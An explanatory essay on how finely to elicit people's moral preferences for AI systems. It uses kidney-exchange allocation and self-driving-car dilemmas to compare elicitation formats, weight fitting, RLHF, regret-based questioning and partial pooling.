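# How Finely to Elicit People's Moral Preferences for an AI System

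## What it means to elicit a moral preference, and how the answers reach an AI system

A moral preference, as the term is used here, is a person's judgment about which of several options is morally better, so far as others can learn it by asking or observing. Moral preference elicitation is the practice of asking people for such judgments about acts, outcomes or policies, and recording their answers in a form that the builders of an AI system can use. Economists and psychologists developed most of the methods to study how people value consumer goods, gambles or clean air. AI researchers have since applied them to decisions that technical standards alone cannot settle, such as whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable collision, or which patient should receive a kidney.

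Anyone eliciting moral preferences has to decide how fine-grained the questions should be. Coarse questions lose distinctions that people care about. Questions finer than people's judgments produce answers that are partly noise, and a system built on those answers will treat the noise as real preferences. Kidney allocation is a convenient example because the choice is simple to state and the stakes are high. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that the patient who gets the kidney typically gains decades of life, while the other keeps waiting and may die.

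### One conviction in four formats

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked twenty Americans to imagine themselves as members of the public on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. Suppose a respondent in that role believes that a patient with young children has a stronger claim than a patient without, but not strong enough to outweigh a much longer life for another patient. A developer could record her belief in four elicitation formats, or forms of the question.

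A toggle is a setting with a few fixed positions that applies one rule to every case. For example, she switches on "Give priority to patients with dependents". A vignette is a short description of a single case for her to judge or rate. If a patient with one small child would gain ten years from the transplant, she might rate giving this patient the kidney at +3 on a scale from −4 to +4. In a pairwise comparison, she chooses the better of two options. Patient A would gain twenty years and has no dependents, patient B would gain ten years and has one, and she picks A. A free-text principle is a rule she writes in her own words, such as "Parents of young children should come first, unless the other patient would live much longer."

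All four answers are honest and come from the same conviction. But a system that followed her toggle would give the kidney to B, while one that followed her comparison would give it to A.

### The parts of resolution

Resolution is the amount of detail that an elicitation can record. It depends on the number of answer levels, the considerations the question allows, the contexts it distinguishes, and whether it keeps the respondent's reasons and indecision. A format can be detailed in one of these respects and coarse in another.

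| Format | Answer levels | Considerations | Contexts | Reasons | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle | Usually two | One per switch | None; the rule covers every case | Lost | Lost, unless there is a neutral position |
| Vignette rated −4 to +4 | Nine | All that the description mentions | One case at a time | Lost, unless there is room for comment | Blurred: 0 may mean "neutral" or "unsure" |
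| Pairwise comparison | Two | All that the two profiles list | One pair at a time | Lost | Lost in a forced choice |
| Free-text principle | No fixed levels | Those she thinks to mention | Those she writes in | Kept, if she gives them | Kept, if she admits it |

A pairwise comparison can pair the coarsest possible answer with detailed descriptions of the options. In the larger of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, respondents chose between two patients, whose profiles listed five features with four to six values each. That makes 2,880 possible patients and more than four million possible pairs, of which one respondent saw at most 600. For the rest, a developer has to rely on a model to predict her choices.

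Two people can give the same answer for different reasons, which makes the reasons easy to overlook. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed counted past drinking or smoking against a patient because it might predict poor care of the new kidney. Others held the patient responsible for the illness. Both groups would choose the non-drinker over the drinker, but they might well disagree about a drinker who has since completed treatment. A developer could not predict that disagreement from their earlier choices alone. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, makes the same criticism of AI training in general, arguing that preference data leave out why people chose as they did and in what circumstances.

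Six of the twenty interviewees expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. A forced-choice question, which allows no answer such as "equal" or "I cannot decide", would have recorded each of those uncertain judgments as a definite choice.

### From answer to behaviour

Developers have three main routes for getting such answers into a system. On the most transparent of them, they fit numerical weights to people's choices. Each patient receives a score, the sum of the patient's features multiplied by their weights, and a statistical model links the scores to the choices. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

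P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores. In the pair from the committee, patient A would gain 10 more years than B, which puts A ahead by 1.0 at a weight of 0.1 a year. Patient B has one more dependent, at a weight of 0.5. A's score is therefore 0.5 higher, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that the respondent will choose A about 62% of the time. In practice the developer works backwards from the recorded choices to find the weights that make those choices most probable.

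The ratio of the weights captures the moral judgment that one dependent counts for as much as five years of life, while their overall size reflects how consistently people choose. If both weights double, a dependent is still worth five years, but the gap grows to 1.0 and the chance of choosing A rises to 73%. The original 62% is also ambiguous once a developer pools many people's answers. Each person might pick A 62 times in 100, or 62% of people might always pick A and the rest never.

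*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) incorporates survey answers of this kind into a matching algorithm for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. In simulation, the new algorithm satisfied the survey participants' preferences better than its predecessors did.

For language models, developers more often use fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts an existing model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's responses, and a second model learns to predict their judgments as a reward score. Training then shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The resulting preference is spread over the whole network, so no one can look up the weight given to a dependent. RLHF still has to assume a model of how people choose,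 because the algorithm cannot observe what a person values and has to approximate it from comparisons, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains. The study tried to make people's choices fit the assumed model, rather than changing the model to fit people, by redesigning the interface and, in one experiment, changing only the question.

The remaining route is to keep the answer as text. A developer can put the respondent's sentence in the prompt (the instructions a language model receives along with a request) or in a constitution (a written set of principles used to train the model or judge its responses). This preserves her "unless". But her sentence doesn't specify how many years make a life "much longer", so the trade-off depends on how the language model interprets her words in each new case.

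Elicitation formats can be combined fairly freely with the routes by which answers reach the system. For example, comparisons can be used to fit weights or to fine-tune a model, and a toggle can set a weight or insert a line into a prompt.

### How answers mislead a system

Answers can mislead a system in four ways, whichever route the developer takes.

Survey questions can omit a distinction that people care about. Two of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted priority for patients with young dependents specifically. A survey that counts dependents without giving their ages cannot record that view, so a system built on the survey will not act on it.

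They can also create a preference that nobody holds. Three other interviewees cared only whether a patient had any dependents, so for them a patient with three has no better claim than a patient with one. A model that adds 0.5 for each dependent still predicts a 73% chance of choosing the patient with three when everything else is equal. Averaging across people can do the same. If half the respondents give dependents no weight and the other half give them a weight of 1.0, the average is 0.5, and the system will trade one dependent for five years of life, even though half the respondents think the right figure is zero and the other half think it is ten.

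The last step often overstates certainty. The 62% in the worked case describes a close call, but a system that simply gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score will choose A every time such a pair comes up, and its behaviour will not show that the judgment was nearly tied.

Finally, developers may apply answers to cases that the answers were not about. Boerstler and colleagues listed child dependents in one study and elderly dependents in the other, and a weight learned from answers about children would be a poor guide to decisions about the elderly. The mismatch can begin in the survey, because people add details to a sketchy question until it is real enough to answer, as Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick observe in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*. If a respondent reads "one dependent" and pictures a toddler, the answer is about toddlers and may not apply to other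 dependents.

### Ready-made or constructed

Saying that an answer erased or overstated a preference assumes that the person had the preference before anyone asked. Researchers have argued about this assumption for decades. *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, a 1991 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, notes that survey researchers, economists and students of decision-making start from very different assumptions about what values people have available to report, so they run different risks of reading too much or too little into a response.

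*Preferences as fairness judgments* explains that standard economic theory represents a person's values as a complete and transitive ranking of options. The ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If people have such a ranking, every sound way of asking about their preferences should recover the same order.

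Four years after Fischhoff's article, Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* and concluded that people often form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question makes prominent. In one experiment at a Las Vegas casino, players chose a bet with a likely small win about as often as one with an unlikely large win. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the likely win put a higher price on the other bet. Another experiment concerned two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the two, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more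 lives.

The same thing happens with explicitly moral questions. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, described pairs of programmes for a fictitious cancer. One programme saved more patients, and the other spared them a painful symptom. People favoured the life-saving programme as the more ethical to fund in 85% of pairs when they did a matching task, and in 60% when they chose or rated. These figures are somewhat weakened because many online participants were excluded for failing a comprehension check. But the pattern also appeared when 138 students answered in two formats about two weeks apart, with 59% in one format and 44% in the other, so differences between groups of people cannot explain it.

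There is also evidence on the other side. Slovic himself reports that economists eliminated the reversals between bets in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though a survey about kidneys has none of these. A study of health preferences, *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, found little sign that reflection changed people's answers, and suggested that only a minority develop their preferences during elicitation. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* reports that broad life values are typically stable and take years to change fundamentally.

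These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they construct specific preferences from more basic values. On that account, the committee member may be sure that children matter and still have no view on how many years of a stranger's life one child should outweigh until somebody asks her. The kidney data fit this account. Boerstler and colleagues found that people almost never changed their answers when they saw the easy pairs again, but changed them about 10–18% of the time on the controversial pairs.

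The two views have different implications for how much detail to ask for. If preferences are ready-made, finer questions measure them more precisely. Each answer contains some random error, which averages out over more answers, and the main drawback is that answering more questions tries the respondent's patience. If people construct their preferences, a finer question may produce the detail that it seems to measure. A respondent who has never considered whether a second dependent should count for as much as the first can still drag a slider to 70, but the slider itself will have influenced that answer a good deal.

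Collecting more data does not remove bias caused by the format. With 10,000 answers, the sampling error on an even split is about half a percentage point, but if the format has shifted everyone's answers by ten points, that shift remains. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that in RLHF, structured corruption of the training comparisons did far more damage than random noise at the same rate. However, variation in constructed answers is not always error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that people hold a range of considerations on political topics and answer from whichever are salient at the time. These considerations may all be legitimate, in which case a developer who averages them into one precise weight loses accurate information about the respondent.

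People can construct an answer to a toggle as easily as to a slider, so all this favours helping them construct better answers rather than simply asking coarser questions. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that designers of value surveys should work as "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", taking respondents through the separate dimensions of a choice before combining them. For the kidney committee, that would mean more detail about considerations and reasons, and probably less effort on finer scales. The person asking the questions would also help shape the answers. Slovic relays the philosopher MacLean's worry about doctors who help patients form their preferences. MacLean thinks they should do so knowingly and without dominating the patient.

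## Deciding which moral distinctions the system needs to know

Before choosing a format, a developer should list the decisions the system will make, along with the options, the information available, and any rule that already settles the matter for each one. The developer can then keep only the distinctions that could change a decision on the list, out of all those people might draw, such as between drinkers and non-drinkers or between one dependent and two. The rest can be dropped, even if people feel strongly about them. The number of answers is limited, so each distinction kept leaves fewer answers for the others, and splitting a consideration into parts can by itself change how much weight people give it.

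For a kidney exchange, a short list might look like this.

| Decision | What already settles it | What the developer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Which donors can give to which patients | Medical tests | Nothing |
| Whether to help two patients or three | A rule that more transplants come first | Nothing, once the exchange has adopted the rule |
| Whom to help when two plans allow equally many transplants | Nothing | Which kinds of patient come first |
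| How far the chances of different groups may drift apart over the years | Nothing | What people think of the rule as a whole |

The distinction in the last row is easy to miss because it never comes up in a single case. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss people who want a rule to spread its harms proportionately or to treat groups equally. Their preference in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others, so they cannot express this priority by choosing between two patients. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases, however many comparisons people make.

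### What the weights decide in a kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, worked through the whole process for the third row of the table. They first asked 100 people to name four patient characteristics that an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as a relevant characteristic, partly because the instructions had used it as an example. Health behaviour such as drinking came up 53 times, general health 44 and dependents 18. The researchers kept only the first three. People answer an open question with what comes to mind, so a low count is weak evidence that they would reject a characteristic if asked about it directly. It is also weak evidence of how many decisions the characteristic would change.

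Each characteristic then got two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, and 289 new participants judged all 28. From the 8,092 answers, a Bradley-Terry model produced one score per profile, running from 1.00 for the young, healthy, light drinker to 0.003 for the old, heavy drinker with cancer. (These scores are exponentials of the ones in the earlier formula, so the chance of choosing a profile is its score divided by the sum of the two.)

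The algorithm uses the scores only after it has determined how many people it can help. It treats each patient and donor as a pair and looks for closed loops, in which every donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient. On its first pass, it finds the set of loops that yields the most transplants, regardless of who the patients are. On its second pass, it considers only the sets that reach that number and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. If the two type-B patients differ only in age, the second pass gives the transplant to the younger one. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break such ties because they had never asked anyone to weigh two patients of one kind against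 three of another.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the original algorithm and the new one both matched about 61.7% of pairs, but the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was in pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

In a further experiment the researchers discarded the sizes of the scores and kept only their order, giving the eight profiles evenly spaced weights from 1.000 down to 0.993. The top score had been more than four times the second, and now the two differed by a thousandth. The matchings hardly changed. In principle they could have. Take one swap that helps a top-profile and a bottom-profile patient, and another that helps two patients with the second-ranked profile. The original scores favour the first swap by 1.00 to 0.47, while the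 evenly spaced weights favour the second by 1.998 to 1.993. Conflicts like this were evidently too rare in the simulations to matter much.

Imprecise weights can therefore do only limited harm in this system. They never reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching, and they matter mainly when they put two profiles in the wrong order. A developer could skip asking exactly how much more a 30-year-old's claim counts, and ask instead about profiles whose order is in doubt. A wrong order would still hurt the people who already have the worst chances of a match.

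The protection also depends on the limited use of the weights. A system that used them to choose between saving two patients and saving three would need to know how much more important one patient is than another, which the survey does not measure. As Freedman and colleagues note, the fourfold gap between the top two weights reflects how rarely respondents passed over the first profile. It does not mean that saving that patient is four times as important.

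A single set of scores hides disagreement between people. Freedman's follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tested whether this matters by fitting a bell-shaped distribution of weights to the same survey answers. Whenever a new pair entered the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a random set of weights from the distribution and used it to rank the possible recipients of the donor's kidney. On a scale where 1 is the best of the eight profiles, the typical recipient ranked 3.24, compared with 3.66 under the single set of scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. All three versions matched about 62% of patients. The improvement in rank is partly built in, because the ranks come from the same random draws that the new algorithm uses to choose recipients. But the choice of patients also changed. With the single set of scores, the algorithm almost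 always matched patients with the top profile, whereas the random draws sometimes put other profiles first. Disagreement between people therefore passes the test for the decision list, but the exact size of the average weight does not.

### Asking only what could change the decision

Freedman and colleagues found after the survey that precise weights were unnecessary. A developer can also check whether they are needed while still asking questions, using regret, which is how much worse the system's choice is than the best available choice, judged by the person's true values. Nobody knows those values, but the answers so far rule out some possibilities. For each option, the developer calculates the largest regret under any remaining set of values, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Decision theorists call this minimax regret.

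Suppose the committee member's answers show that she values one dependent at between three and seven years of life. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, and B has one more dependent. A is the better choice at every value in her range, so the worst-case regret is zero and another question about dependents would not change the decision. If A would gain only five more years, either choice could be wrong by as much as two years, and another question might be worth her time. *RIGA* (2023) describes the general stopping rule of asking questions until the worst-case regret falls below a tolerance fixed in advance.

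A system can choose well after asking about only a small share of the values it doesn't know. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) simulated a system that shares computing resources between servers, with 900 unknown values. Their method asked about only 12% of them, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. In smaller random problems, it found the best policy while about two-thirds of the original uncertainty remained. Unlike real people, however, the simulated users answered without error.

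Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested a related method on real people with a moral question. The method, from *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), chooses each comparison for its effect on the final recommendation. The 193 participants compared policies, from a set of 25, for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. They saw outcomes such as the life-years each policy would save and the survival rates of six age groups. Each participant answered ten questions selected by the method and ten random ones, then chose between the two resulting policies. Of the 155 people with a preference, about 94 preferred the policy from the selected questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions.

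That gain is useful, but much smaller than the simulations with error-free answers might suggest. The design also helps with the last row of the decision list, because someone who cares about how a policy treats different age groups can see the groups' survival rates side by side.

### Dividing sixty answers among six contexts

Some distinctions are not worth drawing even though they could change a decision. Suppose a respondent answers 60 yes-or-no questions about whether a patient with dependents should come first, ten for each of six age groups. The developer wants to know how often she would say yes in each group, and must decide whether to estimate six separate rates or a single one.

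If her true rate of saying yes is p, one answer has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The average of n answers has a variance of about 0.25/n. With ten answers, the expected squared error is 0.25/10 = 0.025, which corresponds to a typical error of about 16 percentage points. Pooling all 60 answers cuts the sampling error to 0.25/60, or about 0.004. But pooling gives every context the same estimate, so it also misses whatever real differences there are. Writing τ² for the variance of her true rates between contexts:

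Pooled error ≈ 0.25/60 + τ²

Separate error ≈ 0.25/10

Separate estimates are better only if τ² is larger than 0.025 − 0.004, or about 0.021, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If she would say yes 55% of the time in some age groups and 65% in others, the developer will describe her more accurately by ignoring age.

The raw rates alone don't show whether the six contexts differ. Even if the contexts were identical, rates based on ten answers each would have a spread of about 14 points by chance, so a difference between 40% in one context and 70% in another may be noise.

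There is a compromise between the two, called partial pooling or shrinkage, which moves each context's estimate part of the way towards the overall average:

Estimate = overall rate + w × (context's own rate − overall rate)

Here w = τ² / (τ² + 0.021), so the estimate gives more weight to a context's own rate when the true rates differ more between contexts. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

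| True spread between contexts (τ) | One pooled rate | Six separate rates | Partial pooling | Share of the difference kept (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8.2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 10 points | 11.9 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 32% |
| 14.4 points | 15.8 | 15.8 | 12.1 | 50% |
| 20 points | 21.0 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 66% |

Say she answers yes 60% of the time overall, but says yes to nine of ten questions about patients in their thirties. If the true spread between groups is 10 points, the estimate for that group is about 70%. If the spread is 20 points, the estimate is about 80%.

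Statisticians have long used partial pooling. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used it to predict baseball players' batting averages, building on a 1961 proof that shrinkage gives a lower total squared error than separate averages. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, pooled moral judgments across people instead of contexts. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare, and fitted a model to each person's first eight answers to predict the next five. Adding respondents to the sample kept improving the partially pooled model but did not improve a model that treated everyone separately. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) applies partial pooling to altruistic choices for the same reason,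 to avoid fitting one person's noise.

These gains depend on assumptions that may not hold for moral data. The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the previous ones, so a respondent who remembers her last answer and repeats it gives less information than the same number of independent answers would. It also treats the contexts as interchangeable before any answers are collected. If the developer already knows that one context is special, such as one where the patients are children, pulling its estimate towards the adult average is a mistake. Kim and colleagues assume that the weights of people in a group follow a bell curve around the group's average, which suits mild variation better than a group split into two camps. The developer also has to estimate τ², usually from many respondents, because six rates from one person give only a very rough figure.

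Shrinkage lowers the total error across contexts but can make the estimate for a particular context worse, especially the most unusual one. If the respondent really would say yes every time in one age group, the estimate for that group will be too low.

### The case for simple weights

A developer with few answers might do better not to fit weights at all. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that predicted outcomes such as students' grades from several measures. The simplest method is to put every measure on a common scale, make sure it counts in the right direction, and add the measures up with equal weights. For 90 psychology students with ten measures each, predictions from equal weights correlated 0.60 with later grades, compared with 0.57 for fitted weights tested on students outside the sample used to fit them. Fitted weights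 did better at telling neurosis from psychosis, by 0.46 to 0.34, but the researchers had 861 patients to learn from. Dawes estimates that fitted weights start to do better at about 15 to 20 observations per predictor.

Equal weights do so well because, near the best weights, even large changes in the weights make little difference to the resulting ranking. Dawes, following earlier work, calls this a flat maximum. For example, if X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. This helps explain why Freedman's kidney matchings barely changed.

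The result holds only if somebody chooses the right considerations and knows whether more of each is better or worse. That direction must be consistent, whatever the values of the other considerations. The considerations also must not be negatively correlated, but in moral choices they often are. Once the developer has removed options that are worse in every respect, those that remain tend to be good on one consideration and bad on another. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the correlation between the two totals drops from 0.80 to 0.50, so the weights matter much more.

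A dispute over police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s shows how the choice of considerations can change how much each one counts. Policymakers could not agree how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights, which led to a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure. The city council accepted it. However, the two risks turned out to be almost perfectly correlated across bullets, so equal weights came close to counting harm twice and stopping power once, a balance that may have been right but that nobody chose by setting a weight.

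Dawes could check the predictions made with equal weights against grades and diagnoses. A kidney committee has no such outcome to check against, so a developer can at most show that equal weights reproduce people's own choices. Dawes also defends equal weights mainly for picking the best of several candidates.

A weight cannot express an absolute prohibition, because enough of some other good can outweigh a violation in any weighted sum. If people think that race must never affect who gets a kidney, any weight on race is wrong, however small. The developer should leave race out of the scores, as Freedman and colleagues did, and check that no other characteristic acts as a proxy for it. Other prohibitions should be fixed constraints in the algorithm, like the rule that a matching must reach the maximum number of transplants. Partial pooling would also weaken a prohibition by pulling it towards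 the average of less important cases.

Rare cases with high stakes create a related problem, because a correlation measures how well a rule does across all cases. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets all but ten right, so it is correct 99.9% of the time. If each of the ten mistakes does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary one, together they do as much harm as 10,000 ordinary mistakes. Critics of Dawes made a similar point, that some misclassifications are worse than others. Dawes replied that they had not specified how bad each kind was. The developer of a moral decision list can specify this, at least roughly, and can give the entries where mistakes would do serious harm their own questions, even if those entries seldom come up.

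### Counting the answers before asking anyone

Survey designers often start from Johnson and Orme's rule of thumb for discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between described options. Under this rule, the number of respondents should exceed 500c/(t × a), where c is the largest number of values any feature can take, t is the number of questions per person and a is the number of options per question. *Preferences for postpartum pelvic floor muscle rehabilitation among pregnant women* used up to four values per feature, ten questions per person and three options per question, which gave a minimum of 67 people. Freedman's survey, with two values, 28 questions and two options, would need only 18. If one of its features had six values and each person answered ten questions, it would need more than 150.

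*Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, a review of such studies, warns that these rules are not meant to be strictly accurate. More exact calculations need advance estimates of the weights, which usually means running a pilot. The rule of thumb also concerns a group's average preferences, so the developer cannot use it to judge whether one person's answers are enough to estimate her own weights, or whether the group's answers are enough to estimate separate weights for each context.

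Dawes's ratio of 15 to 20 answers per weight gives a first estimate of how many questions one person must answer. With five considerations, that means 75 to 100 answers before fitted weights are likely to beat equal ones. Letting every pair of considerations interact adds ten weights and raises the requirement to between 225 and 300 answers. These figures are probably too low, because the ratio comes from predicting numerical outcomes, and a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a number.

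The developer can also use the earlier calculation to find how many answers are needed to estimate contexts separately. With k contexts of equal size, separate estimates beat a pooled one only if the total number of answers exceeds 0.25 × (k − 1)/τ², where τ is the true spread across contexts. If that spread is 10 points, each context after the first requires another 25 answers, so six contexts need more than 125. If it is 5 points, they need more than 500. Showing that two particular contexts differ is harder. A developer needs nearly 100 answers in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

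In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, because being undecided shows that the competing considerations are nearly balanced. The reduction with real respondents will depend on whether they choose this option because they are torn or because they want to finish the survey faster. Without a reduction, a developer who can ask each person only 60 questions and expects a spread of 10 points will have enough answers for three separate contexts but not four.

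## Asking with toggles and sliders

With a toggle, the committee member can set a rule directly in one answer, whereas fitting even one weight takes many. When she switches on "Give priority to patients with dependents", she sets a policy for every pair of patients the system will compare, including pairs she has never thought about. If she rereads the policy a year later and decides it is wrong, she can switch it off. To correct a fitted weight, she would have to answer more questions and wait for the developer to refit the model.

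A toggle also lets a respondent state a prohibition directly. She can set one switch to "ignore race," whereas in pairwise comparisons she can only choose as if she had not noticed anyone's race. Governments state some rules directly too. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the German transport ministry followed an ethics commission in barring the use of gender or age to decide whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone.

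### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a knob that the passenger of a self-driving car sets in advance. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. Impartial mode gives every life the same importance, so the car minimises the number of deaths and settles ties by a default or at random. They proposed it partly for legal reasons. A driver who saves her own life at someone else's expense may be able to plead necessity, but that defence might not protect a programmer who made the choice for her months earlier. The knob returns the choice, and much of the responsibility for it, to the person in the car.

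Three positions are enough for simple cases, but each position also determines what the car does in cases the passenger may not have considered. If a passenger picks altruistic mode while travelling alone and leaves it on, she has also set the car to sacrifice her and her three children for one pedestrian on a later trip. Contissa and colleagues suggest that passengers could change the setting when a child is on board, but this works only if they remember to do it.

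Even "impartial" has more than one meaning. Suppose driving straight on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car programmed to minimise expected deaths would drive on, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.8. If it were programmed to protect whoever faces the greatest risk, it would swerve, because the pedestrian's 90% risk is higher than each passer-by's 60%. Contissa and colleagues favour minimising expected deaths. A passenger who selects "impartial" has not chosen between the two rules, so the programmer has to make that choice.

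The proposal also includes a continuous version of the knob, because real crashes involve probabilities. The passenger picks a number x between 0 and 1 as the weight of her own life, and a third party's life gets the weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the action with the lower result. At x = 0.6, a 50% risk to the passenger from swerving counts as 0.30, and a 90% risk to a pedestrian from driving on counts as 0.36, so the car swerves. If the risk to the pedestrian were 70%, it would count as 0.28 and the car would drive on.

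This slider records more than the three-way knob, but its positions are harder to understand. The table shows what some positions imply when the pedestrian will certainly die unless the car swerves.

| Position (x) | Value of the passenger's life, relative to the pedestrian's | Greatest risk to the passenger at which the car still swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% |
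| 0.9 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

Moving the slider from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the relative value of a passenger's life from 1 to 1.5, while moving it the same distance from 0.89 to 0.99 raises it from about 8 to 99. A passenger who sets it to 0.9 because she feels strongly about her own safety may not realise that the car will let a pedestrian die rather than expose her to a 12% risk of death. A developer who offers a slider like this should label it with consequences as well as numbers. Contissa and colleagues think the law would also have to limit how selfish a setting can be, and that a manufacturer whose knob allowed settings beyond the limit would share the liability.

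The person who sets the knob also benefits from it. Scientific American describes earlier surveys of nearly 2,000 people, in which participants said that a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally but that they would rather buy one that put the occupants first. A knob inside the car therefore reflects both moral judgment and self-interest. A slider for how candid an AI assistant should be when negotiating for its user would raise the same problem. To learn what people think is right, a developer could ask which setting everyone's system should have.

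### The Moral Machine's forced choices

The best-known dispute over whether to ask about rules or cases also concerns self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported on 39.61 million decisions by visitors to the Moral Machine website from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw unavoidable accidents, each with two possible outcomes, and clicked on the outcome they found preferable. The accidents varied in nine ways. In each session of thirteen, two accidents each focused on gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives, and one was entirely random. The other three factors, which varied across all the accidents, were whether the car had to swerve, whether it endangered passengers or only pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

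The researchers separated these influences with conjoint analysis, which estimates the effect of one feature on people's choices by averaging over all the others. For age, they compared how often young and old characters survived, whatever else differed between the groups. The gap was 49 percentage points, so visitors spared the young roughly three times out of four. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They favoured women, fit people and people of high status less strongly. Because the sample was whoever came to the website, Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They also noted that a preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German rule.

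Visitors had no way to reply that a car should ignore age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this mattered. The study recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population, and asked about one feature at a time as a general policy. About half the participants had to choose which group the car should kill and which it should save. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Of those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did.

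People may have liked the extra option because it did not mention killing. So Bigman and Gray asked 843 Americans the same questions with a different third answer, under which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

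In a further study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. This is weaker evidence against using any particular personal feature than it looks, because the second car combined several kinds of discrimination. Someone who would save a child before an adult, but objects to saving executives before homeless people, could express that objection only by voting against the use of age as well.

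### What the sliders added

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues pointed out that on half the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the version that mentioned killing than with Bigman and Gray's original wording. That is a large framing effect, but the two versions went to different samples, so wording may not explain all of it. Wording made little difference on gender, where the share was only about five points lower.

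The reply also argued that the Moral Machine had let people express impartiality indirectly. Someone who thought a car should ignore age could have decided on another basis, such as whether the car had to swerve, and if millions had done so, age would have had no measurable effect. This is true, but visitors would have had to think of this strategy and stick to it. A person can believe that age should not count and still use it to break a tie when the website requires an answer.

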